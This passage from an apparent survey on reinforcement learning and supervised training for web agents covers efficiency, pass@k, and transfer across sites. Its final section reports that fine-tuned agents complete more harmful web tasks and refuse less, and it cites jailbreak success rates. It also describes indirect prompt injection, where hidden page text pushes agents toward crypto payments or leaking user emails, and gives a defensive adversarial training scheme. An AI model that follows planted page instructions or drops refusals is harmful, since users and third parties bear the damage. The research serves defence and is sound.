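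All four patterns were present early in training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that RL amplified them without adding new kinds of reasoning. They also describe two long shopping sessions in which the trained agent recovered from setbacks. When filtering or sorting didn't work, it opened products directly, and when a product was unsuitable, it went back to the results. They don't show how the agent handled the same tasks before RL, so these examples can't establish that RL taught it to recover.

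### How behaviour shifts during training

The before-and-after figures don't show how the agents changed during training. Wei and colleagues tracked their GRPO agents on WebArena's sites throughout and divided the training curves into three phases.

| Phase | Reward | Text written per session | Interactions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring skills | Rises quickly | Rises sharply | Rise |
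| Refining the policy | Levels off and fluctuates | Stays level | Fall |
| Stabilising | Rises slowly | Rises a little | Stay level |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama agents followed similar patterns. In the middle phase, the agents did about as well as before with fewer interactions, so they had become more efficient. Wei and colleagues suggest that they were also trying different strategies, but a flat reward curve can't show this without a count of the different routes the agents tried.

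The number of interactions can also change without training. When the same team prompted o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write out its thinking in a set format, its average rose from 5 interactions to 10 and its success rate from 15.9% to 36.9%, so it had evidently been stopping too early.

### Search agents learn to keep going

Agents that search for information can come to use more tool calls and longer sessions during RL. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions with a search engine and a page-reading tool. During RL, the model's average rose from about 11 tool calls per session to over 16, and sessions grew to more than 40,000 tokens, most of them text returned by the tools. Over the same period, its score rose from 7.9% to 15.7% on BrowseComp and from 21.3% to 32.0% on the Chinese version.

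Training on these questions rewards persistence, because an agent that gives up after a few searches will rarely answer them correctly. A model wrote each question after exploring the web, then repeatedly rewrote it to remove names, dates and other clues. In one question, "Manchester United" became "a First Division giant". Claude 4 Sonnet correctly answered 86.6% of the original questions and 67.1% of the rewritten ones, and its average number of turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9.

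Liu and colleagues also raised the session limit during training, from 50 turns to 75 and then 100. The average of 16 calls is well below even the first limit, so the higher limits probably explain little of the rise, though they would have let the longest sessions continue. Tool calls and scores rose together, but the extra searches may not have caused the improvement. Capping the number of calls during evaluation would test whether they did.

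The contrast with OpenWebRL makes sense because an agent that has already booked the right hotel room can only do harm by clicking again, whereas an agent looking for a missing fact may find it with another search. But there is little evidence for a general rule. The two projects set very different limits, and the number of interactions by WebArena agents rose before it fell. When Yang and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter OpenWebRL agent's evaluation limit from 30 steps to 50, its average success rate rose only from 68.7% to 69.2%, with a gain on Online-Mind2Web and a loss on DeepShop.

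SFT alone can shorten an agent's sessions, without RL. RMSWeb (Liu et al.) compares two models trained only with SFT and reports that one took 12.9% to 19.7% fewer steps on the tasks it solved. The teacher that produced this model's demonstrations retried each task with a written reflection on its previous attempt. The reflections didn't go into the training data, but they shortened the demonstrations from 16.2 steps to 13.7, and the student learned the shorter routes. On Online-Mind2Web, it averaged 16.0 steps on the tasks it solved, compared with 19.4 for the other model, with a similar success rate. A team that wants a faster agent can therefore get much of the improvement from better demonstrations.

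### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to do things it couldn't do before or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The answer affects where to spend money, because if RL only adds reliability, the model's earlier training limits what it can do.

The case for the limited view comes mainly from mathematics. According to Clay and colleagues, Yue and others (2025) found that RL-trained models beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but that the base models catch up as the number of attempts grows. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" and attributes this to sparse rewards, huge numbers of possible actions and the model's reliance on its own attempts. GRPO cannot learn from a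 group of attempts that contains no success, which fits this view. In RMSWeb, the SFT model solved far more tasks in three attempts than in one, and Liu and colleagues' stated aim for RL was to make the model succeed dependably on the first attempt.

Both sides rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers run $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes and estimate

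$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

then average over tasks. The table shows three imaginary agents on 100 tasks.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL: can do 50 tasks, each 20% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| More dependable: same 50 tasks, each 80% of the time | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| More able: 60 tasks, each 20% of the time | 12% | 35% | 60% |

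Both improved agents beat the original at one and four attempts. The dependable agent's lead disappears only at large $k$, where the more able agent's lead grows.

OpenWebRL provides only limited evidence on whether RL teaches an agent new strategies or makes it more reliable. Yang and colleagues gave the base, SFT and RL versions up to four attempts at each task, and the RL version led at every $k$ on all three live benchmarks, with a pass@4 above 90%. They interpret this as a sign that the agent learned a wider range of workable strategies. It may have, but a model that had only become more reliable would produce the same pattern up to $k=4$. The results do rule out the possibility that RL improved the first attempt but lowered pass@4 by making all the attempts alike.

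Even when $k$ is large, failing every attempt doesn't prove that an agent lacks the ability to do a task. An agent that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Scoring errors also accumulate as $k$ grows. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed sessions at random, an agent that can never do a task gets a pass@4 of 34% on it and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. Large-$k$ comparisons are therefore most convincing when a program can check the answers and a lucky guess is unlikely.

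### A test with 64 attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation for training an agent that answers questions with a search tool. For each question, the tool searches only ten paragraphs rather than the web. The hardest questions need two searches in sequence, for example to identify a film's director and then find that person's nationality. The team trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and another by imitation, using the same 200 questions.

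On 100 sequential test questions, the untrained agent succeeded on 36.3% of single attempts and the RL agent on 33.5%. With 64 attempts per question, the RL agent solved 81 questions at least once, compared with 77 for the untrained agent and 73 for the imitation agent. The RL agent overtook the untrained agent at around four attempts and its lead then grew, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

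The numbers are too small to establish Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that RL expanded what the agent can do. The RL agent gained the ability to solve five questions and lost it on one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems without a search tool, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. There is stronger evidence that the RL agent can solve more questions than the imitation agent. Nine questions were solvable only by the RL agent and one only by the imitation agent, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time, although the test involved just one model of each kind.

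Their explanation also narrows the disagreement between the two sides. They found that RL shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had, especially those that more often led to a correct answer, and added few new ones. In 64 attempts at a question, the base agent tried 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL agent 46 and the imitation agent 15. RL also did not teach the agent to make longer chains of searches, since both the RL and base agents stopped benefiting from extra searches after two. On this account, a "new ability" is a strategy that the base model used too rarely for it to show up in 64 attempts, so gaining one is hard to distinguish from becoming more dependable.

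Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not RL itself. They trained a model on a single competition maths problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to about 10%, while partial credit for intermediate results raised it to 92%. The improvement is striking but is weak evidence of a new ability, because a model with a 3.9% success rate would already solve the problem at least once in 64 attempts about 92% of the time. They also tested a version trained to suppress the correct answer. It started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although its partial scores rose. Partial credit evidently helps a model build on rare behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show RL creating a complete solution from nothing.

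### Learning to predict what an action does

Whether RL widens or narrows an agent's range may depend on the SFT that comes before it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this with agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Ordinary SFT trains the model only on the demonstrator's actions. The team also trained it to predict the terminal's output after each action, using the same demonstrations. Each token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Write $\ell_{\text{act}}$ for the sum of these losses over the $N_{\text{act}}$ action tokens, and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ for the sum over the $N_{\text{out}}$ output tokens. With $\lambda$ as the weight on predicting output, training minimises

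$$\frac{\ell_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{out}}}{N_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,N_{\text{out}}}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary SFT, and the default is 1. The deployed agent never has to write terminal output, but the model must learn what each command does in order to predict that output.

Both versions then went through the same GRPO training. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's results, in percent, on 89 terminal tasks before and after RL.

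| SFT trained on | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 → 12.3 | 18.2 → 18.7 | 21.9 → 21.0 | 24.7 → 23.6 |
| Actions and output | 7.9 → 11.0 | 16.1 → 19.3 | 19.7 → 23.6 | 22.5 → 27.0 |

RL added 3.1 points to pass@1 in both cases. After ordinary SFT, it slightly lowered pass@16, in line with the limited view. After SFT on actions and output, it raised pass@16 by 4.5 points. The same RL method on the same tasks thus produced both patterns that researchers disagree about. The final difference at 16 attempts is only three tasks, 24 versus 21, so the result needs repeating. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the version trained on output finished ahead at every $k$, including $k=1$.

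Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to ordinary SFT, which left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before any fine-tuning. After RL, the agent trained on terminal output made more varied choices than the other agent, mostly in the details of a command, such as settings and file paths. In one task that only this agent solved, it varied the launch settings of a virtual machine one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. Extra randomness alone doesn't explain the advantage. When the team raised the other agent's sampling temperature to make its choices equally varied, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks.

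The timing of the prediction training mattered too. A version that learned to predict output first and imitate actions afterwards did no better than ordinary SFT when given 16 attempts. But the implicit world modelling described earlier uses a similar order and helped on WebShop, so the best order may depend on the environment.

Web-agent projects that mask out the pages during SFT discard the training signal from predicting page text, but using it may be harder in a browser. A page can run to thousands of tokens, many of them from menus and advertisements unrelated to the agent's last action, and an agent that works from screenshots has no page text to predict. OpenWebRL's short text feedback would be a more practical prediction target.

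## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar websites

Papers use "generalisation" for an agent's ability to handle new goals, new sites and new environments. For an agent that has learned to book hotel rooms on one site, a new goal might be finding a room with parking, and a new site might be another booking site with different menus and labels. A new environment might be a company's expense system, where both the pages and the available commands are different. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) count a move from Amazon to eBay as staying within one domain, and point out that much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from this easier kind of transfer.

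### New goals and new sites

Training on some of a site's tasks can help a lot with its other tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on only the easier half of WebShop's tasks. Its score on the harder half rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached when trained on hard tasks.

However, an average can hide losses. Wei and colleagues trained their GRPO agents on 647 WebArena tasks and tested them on 165 others from the same sites. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent's results by site, with task counts inferred from the percentages in the paper.

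| Site | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum (Reddit) | 8 of 19 (42.1%) | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
| Code hosting (GitLab) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |
| Store management | 8 of 35 (22.9%) | 17 of 35 (48.6%) |
| Map | 7 of 26 (26.9%) | 7 of 26 (26.9%) |
| Shop | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The gain of 11 tasks on GitLab is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of three on the forum could be. The Llama agent's success rate on the map site also fell, from 33.3% to 23.1%. This comparison is less reliable, because 33.3% of 26 tasks isn't a whole number and the earlier figure may come from a different test set. A higher average therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on every site, even among sites where the agent has practised.

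Skills can also carry over to new sites of a known kind. *Best-of-Q* (2026) describes a model that ranks an agent's possible actions. After training on other travel sites, including Skyscanner and Momondo, the model was useful on Google Flights, but it needed more data than a version trained on Google Flights itself. The WebGym agent's gain of about 17 points on unfamiliar websites suggests that very broad training can produce large improvements.

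### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

Many researchers expect RL to carry over better than imitation. Their slogan is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model to follow street directions using compass commands such as "north", then tested it with relative commands such as "left". Further RL raised the share of correct steps under the new commands from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further SFT cut it to 1.3%. They also used a card game in which the model had to reach 24 using four cards, and tested it with changed values for the face cards. RL raised success under the new values from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

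The two experiments behind this result changed one rule within a familiar task, and neither involved a website. The RL runs also started from a model already trained with SFT, so the experiments compare more RL with more SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nevertheless presents the result as settled.

*MEM1* (2025) gives some evidence from agents that search for information. Its RL agent trained on tasks with two questions each, while the SFT agent also trained on tasks with one and three. With six questions per task, the RL agent answered 1.63 correctly on average and the SFT agent 0.09. With sixteen questions, they averaged 1.90 and 0. The RL agent did better on these longer tasks, but its share of correct answers still fell from 35% with two questions to 12% with sixteen.

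Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that poor generalization comes from the demonstrations. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt renamed the moves, the Qwen model's success fell from 98% to zero. When the team kept the new prompt but scored answers by the old names, success returned to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction about move names, which had never varied in training.

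Giving the moves random names in every training example raised success with unfamiliar names to 84–92%. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations raised it to 97–100% and also helped on larger puzzles. The RL model scored 55–76% with unfamiliar names, but it was a weak baseline in some cases, since the Llama version solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles.

The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. They note that RL normally learns from eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT gets one correct solution. SFT generalised worse than RL when it had one solution per problem, about as well when it had as many attempts as RL, including wrong ones, and better when those attempts came from the best mixture of sources. The team thinks rare solution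 methods are what transfers, and larger datasets contained more of them.

Both rebuttals relied on RL-trained models, which produced the written reasoning in the Sokoban demonstrations and 90% of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. The rebuttals show that SFT can pass on behaviour that generalises, but much of that behaviour originally came from RL. The result for random move names is an exception, since a search program supplied those demonstrations.

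Web-agent data can easily have the same fault as the fixed Sokoban prompts. If every demonstration of a hotel booking ends with a click on "Reserve", a model can learn to look for that word and then fail on a site whose button says "Book now". Demonstrations from many sites would teach it to interpret the button's label, but RL on a single hotel site would never test whether it had learned to do so.

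### New environments

In a broader test, Xi and colleagues trained models with GRPO in one environment and measured the effect in four others. WebShop is the only shopping site among the five. In SearchQA, the model answers questions with a search tool. TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and BabyAI is a simulated grid world. The table shows each model's WebShop score and its average change, in percentage points, across the environments where it hadn't trained.

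| Trained in | 3B model, WebShop | 3B model, change elsewhere | 7B model, WebShop | 7B model, change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | – | 28.6 | – |
| WebShop | 87.9 | +6.3 | 86.5 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 23.0 | +4.7 | 47.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | −0.7 | 38.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 21.9 | +4.9 | 34.3 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 28.4 | +1.4 | 10.3 | −3.2 |

The models gained an average of about 51 points (3B) and 41 points (7B) in the environment where they trained, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in other environments. Of the 40 scores in other environments, 28 rose, so RL usually helped there, but far less than one might expect from a WebShop score of 87.9%.

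Transfer was strongest between tasks that required similar skills. The untrained model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, the model searched for the key details and picked the right product more often, and the 7B version gained 18.5 points.

Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score the most, from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues say this is because the agent comes to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. But the 3B model saw the same lists, and its WebShop score rose by 13 points after the same training, so this explanation is incomplete at best. The team averaged eight attempts per task, which reduces noise from testing but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

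Liu and colleagues repeated their training runs with three random seeds and got worse results. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld before RL on WebShop and 10.8% after it. RL on Sokoban lowered the model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%. Part of that second drop was probably the model losing what it had recently learned, because it had been briefly trained with RL on WebShop just beforehand. The two studies also used different base models, so it isn't clear why one found mostly small gains and the other mostly losses.

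A warm start helped the model retain its WebShop skill but made it more fragile on Sokoban, which the warm start had not covered. Liu and colleagues made a second starting model by SFT on sessions from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. After RL on Sokoban, this model's WebShop score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But RL on WebShop lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas the model without this SFT had stayed at about 12.5%. A team that doesn't know which environments its agent will face therefore has reason to make the supervised stage as broad as possible.

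The team also added irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of the practice sessions. With this text added in WebShop, the warm-started model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, and it did slightly better on Sokoban and SciWorld. Real web pages contain plenty of irrelevant material, so a practice site stripped down to the essentials may prepare an agent less well than a cluttered one.

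### Training in several environments

The obvious remedy is to train in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop-trained 7B model further on TextCraft, where it reached 82.5%, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone. Its WebShop score barely moved, from 86.5% to 86.3%. Later training on WebShop also reversed the damage from BabyAI training, raising the WebShop score from 10.3% to 83.6%.

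Xi and colleagues describe forgetting as minimal, which fits most, but not all, of their 20 pairs of environments. The score on TextCraft fell from 80.9% to 71.6% after training on SearchQA. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI lost 6 points on ALFWorld and reached only 75.6% on BabyAI, compared with 88.8% from training on BabyAI alone.

Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, gave good results in all of them. That is useful to a team that knows where its agent will work, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform in unfamiliar environments. Training in only two environments is a better test of transfer, because the other three remain unseen. The order of the two made a large difference. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Adding a second environment could also lower scores in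 unseen ones. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but 23.0% after further training on BabyAI.

### Practice on live sites and on replicas

These environments are mostly games and simulations. *WebHarbor* describes a comparison closer to ordinary browsing. *OpenWebRL* had already trained its 4-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint further by RL on live sites, and *WebHarbor* trained the same SFT checkpoint on its own replicas of real websites. The table gives success rates in percent. In the last column, the agent had to log in using details given in the task, whereas WebArena normally starts with the user logged in.

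| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebArena, 226 tasks | WebArena, login required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 60.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 | 21.2 |
| RL on live sites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 16.8 |
| RL on replicas | 81.2 | 70.4 | 28.8 | 26.1 |

RL on live sites greatly improved the agent on other live-site tasks but made it worse on WebArena. The checkpoint before RL solved 59 WebArena tasks, the live-trained agent solved 46, and the replica-trained agent solved 65. The 19-task gap between the two RL agents was statistically significant in the team's paired test. The replica-trained agent's six-task lead over the checkpoint could easily be chance, and five of the six came from the store-management site.

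The benchmarks also differ in how unfamiliar their sites were to the replica-trained agent. The team kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training. WebArena's sites were also new to the agent, and they come from a separate project. Most Online-Mind2Web sites had replicas in the training set, so that benchmark is closer to a test of new goals on known sites.

The two RL runs started from the same weights and used the same GRPO objective, browser tools and type of reward, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They differed in sites and tasks. WebHarbor reports that the live-trained agent practised 2,102 tasks on 704 sites and the replica-trained agent practised 2,288 tasks on 123 replicas.

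A difference in tasks may explain the result. Practice on live sites mostly involves finding and reporting information, whereas many WebArena tasks require a lasting change, such as editing a product or posting to a forum. An agent rewarded only for answers could learn to stop once it has something to report. In the hotel example, it would find the right room and state the price without booking it.

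The breakdown by type of task supports this explanation. On WebArena, the replica-trained agent beat the live-trained one by 21.4 points on transactions and by 10.5 points on tasks that change the site's state. Its lead over the SFT checkpoint also grew from 6 tasks to 11 when the agents had to log in, as one would expect from practice with logins. The exception was the forum, where its successes dropped from 7 tasks to 1.

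Other details fit less well. The live-trained agent also solved fewer tasks on the map site, down from six to three, although map tasks mostly ask for information such as routes and distances. It declined most, proportionally, on the forum, where it went from six tasks to two. Wei and colleagues' 3B agent also did worse on the forum after RL, even though it had practised there. With so few tasks, both forum declines may be noise, or forum tasks may be easy to unlearn for some other reason.

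The comparison also leaves several differences uncontrolled. The replica-trained agent could take up to 50 steps per session in training, the same limit as in the WebArena test, while the live-trained agent's training sessions never exceeded 30 steps. The live sites sometimes blocked the browser, which added noise to the reward, and the two runs had different numbers of updates. Each method produced only one agent.

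The live-site scores warrant more caution than the WebArena scores. The scores for the checkpoint and the live-trained agent come from the OpenWebRL paper, while the WebHarbor team tested its own agent later and excluded sessions that sites had blocked. Changes to the websites or differences in the number of excluded sessions could explain part of the replica-trained agent's lead.

Training two agents on the same replicas, one only on information-seeking tasks and the other on the full mix, would test the explanation directly. Until someone does that, the firmest conclusion is that higher scores on live benchmarks don't guarantee better performance on sites where the agent has to make changes.

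*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) provides separate evidence that training on copies of websites can transfer to unfamiliar ones. The paper reports that small Qwen and Llama models trained on recreated sites made consistent gains over the base models on WebArena-Lite. The training excluded any site that appears in the test benchmarks, so all of the WebArena-Lite sites were new to the agents.

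### Supervised training that transfers

RL isn't the only way to improve an agent on unfamiliar sites. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used only SFT, with demonstrations from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They organised the work like a human annotation project:

1. A model invents 250 user profiles with different backgrounds and goals.
2. For each profile, Gemini explores each of six WebArena sites and writes two tasks per visit. It bases them on things that exist there and adds hints about what a correct result would look like.
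3. Gemini attempts each task on a freshly reset site without seeing the hints or its earlier exploration.
4. A judge that does see the hints decides whether the attempt succeeded, and only successful sessions become training data.

This produced 3,000 tasks and 2,322 successful sessions. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter student, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | Gemini teacher |
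|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| WorkArena | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| WorkArena++, middle level | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| MiniWoB | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

The largest gain was on WorkArena, even though its ServiceNow platform was not in the training data. The student completed about 170 of 330 sessions, compared with 110 before training. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student had learned general skills such as filling in forms, reading tables and filtering lists, which WebArena's store-management and code-hosting sites also require. It gained less on the longer WorkArena++ tasks and still failed about nine times out of ten.

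These results contradict the claim that SFT only memorises. They don't show that SFT generalises as well as RL, because the study didn't include an RL agent trained from the same model on the same tasks. All five benchmarks also ran through BrowserGym, with a common set of observations and commands. WorkArena was a new site, but the student already knew the interface, so some of the gain may come from learning to use BrowserGym properly.

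The quality of the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than their number. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker teacher, succeeded at far fewer tasks but produced more training steps (22,707 against 16,353) because its sessions ran longer. Students trained on its data did substantially worse on WebArena, even though they had lower training loss and so predicted their teacher's actions better.

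## Effects on refusals, resistance to hostile pages, and cheating

Most of the training described so far gives an agent a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, which Hu and colleagues call the standard reward. This reward doesn't measure whether the agent should have done the task. If a hotel owner asks a web agent to post twenty fake reviews of a rival, a verifier that counts the reviews gives 1 to an agent that posts them and 0 to an agent that declines or crashes.

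Training sets for web agents rarely contain harmful requests, so training seldom rewards an agent directly for accepting them. It can still make the agent more likely to accept them, because refusing a harmless task never earns a reward. If seven of eight attempts book the hotel room and the eighth refuses because the task involves a payment, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight with scores of 0 and 1. A penalty for moving away from a reference model offers only weak protection, because the trainer calculates it on the same harmless tasks, and some projects, including OpenWebRL, leave it out.

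The reward also depends largely on the result rather than the steps the agent took to reach it. An agent that books the right room can receive a reward of 1 even if it also followed an instruction hidden in a guest review or paid without asking the user.

### Refusals in chat and in the browser

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before they are made into agents, but they refuse less reliably in the browser. BrowserART, a 2024 test, compared how GPT-4o handled harmful requests as a chatbot and as a browser agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time in the browser, where the testers asked for the harmful task directly. When they combined several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, the figure reached 100%. In another study in the survey, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious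 tasks, though the same model refused all of them in chat.

The underlying model was the same in these comparisons, so agent training can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to refuse in conversations, where it answers questions in prose, whereas in a browser it has to choose the next click, often after thousands of words of page text. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that an agent can fail to refuse even before it has any browser training.

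Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how SFT on harmless browsing affects refusals. They trained three open chat models on the web demonstrations from the WebRL project. Before and after this training, they tested each model on WebArena-Lite and on 63 harmful web tasks from WebDojo, a benchmark they built. The table gives task counts inferred from the paper's percentages.

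| Model | WebArena-Lite success (%) | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 | 28 → 19 |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 | 44 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 | 52 → 19 |

Harmful completions at least doubled in all three models after fine-tuning. Only Llama refused less often on these web tasks, although Hahm and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes agents refuse less. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training, but still rarely. Before training, most of their harmful attempts had failed because they were bad at using websites, and SFT made them better at it. Of Llama's 24 extra harmful completions, 15 correspond to lost refusals and 9 to greater competence.

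Broader evidence of lost refusals comes from agents that write code. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmless coding tasks, and all five refused less afterwards. Refusal rates fell least, by about 3 percentage points, for Qwen2.5 7B (from 6.0% to 3.1%) and GPT-4o mini (from 40.1% to 37.0%), and most, by about 17 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 19.9% to 3.2%).

The size of the web effect is uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different results for the fine-tuned Llama agent. In the first, it completes 61.9% of the harmful tasks and refuses 7.9%. In the second, it completes 76.2% and refuses none. Results can also vary by chance between training runs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless data several times with different random seeds. For the same model and data,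 the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed between runs by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

That study also found that the kind of harmless data matters. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven models and raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. Narrow task data mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although school maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Web demonstrations are narrow in format, like the task data, but each one shows a model doing what a user asked, as the Alpaca examples do. All these runs used SFT, as did those of Hahm and colleagues, so neither study measures what RL does to refusals.

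### Getting the refusals back

Fine-tuned agents still seem to recognise harm, but that recognition is less likely to lead them to refuse. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. In agents that no longer refused, the probe still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". When the team added the probe's direction to the fine-tuned Llama agent's activity, refusals of harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 95.9%. This change could also make the agent refuse harmless tasks.

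The opening words of a response strongly affect whether the model refuses. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Browsing demonstrations never begin that way, and after SFT the model gave high probabilities to openings that carry out the task. Forcing each response to start with "I can't" restored refusals on all 63 harmful tasks but cut success on WebArena-Lite from 22.4% to 10.3%.

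Hahm and colleagues therefore searched for better openings with a method called PING, which leaves the model's weights alone:

1. GPT-4o proposes five candidate openings.
2. The system tries each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks, and adds its success rate on the first group to its refusal rate on the second.
3. The best openings so far serve as examples for the next round, provided that at least one scores well enough.
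4. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the opening with the highest total.

On the web tasks, the chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. The Llama agent refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks with these openings, but only 14.3% when the team instead optimised a sentence to add to the end of the user's request.

The 1.8-point loss may understate how often the agent needlessly refuses. An agent that completes 22% of harmless tasks would lose only 2.2 points if it refused one in ten of them at random, because it would have failed most of those tasks anyway. A stronger agent that refused at the same rate would lose more. PING works only while the harness inserts the opening, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

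External filters add some protection. In the coding tests with the Gemini agent, the refusal rate on harmful tasks was 26.9% with WildGuard, a model that screens requests for harm, 69.5% with PING, and 80.8% with both.

Changing the reward is a more direct remedy. A developer can add harmful tasks to training and give a reward of 1 for declining them, along with similar-looking harmless tasks that the agent must still complete. For example, the request for twenty fake reviews could be paired with a request to post one honest review. Without the harmless tasks, the agent could earn full reward by refusing anything that involves reviews.

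### Hostile pages

An agent that refuses every harmful request from its user can still follow instructions planted in a web page. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same context and has to work out which to follow. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means planting text on a page to redirect the agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

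Preference training can teach an agent to resist hostile pages by using pairs of actions, one better than the other, on the same page. Suppose a guest review on a hotel site includes a sentence directing AI agents to another website. The better action is to go on to check the cancellation terms, and the worse one is to open the other website. But a fixed set of pairs covers only attacks someone has already thought of, and an attacker can reword the text until it no longer resembles those attacks.

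RL can produce new attacks as the agent improves. A second model plays the attacker, and one round of training works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker receives a user's task and a forbidden goal, such as getting the agent to disclose the user's email address, and writes text for a page on a practice website.
2. The agent attempts the user's task on that site.
3. A program or judge checks separately whether the agent completed the task ($T = 1$) and whether it carried out the attacker's goal ($K = 1$).
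4. The two models receive different rewards:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = T - \lambda K, \qquad R_{\text{attacker}} = K.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and an agent that books the room but also leaks the address gets the full reward. With $\lambda = 1$ the same agent gets 0, as it would for doing nothing. Without the $T$ in the agent's reward, the safest policy would be to ignore pages altogether, and the agent would miss the many legitimate instructions on real pages, such as a request to enter the guest's name before continuing.

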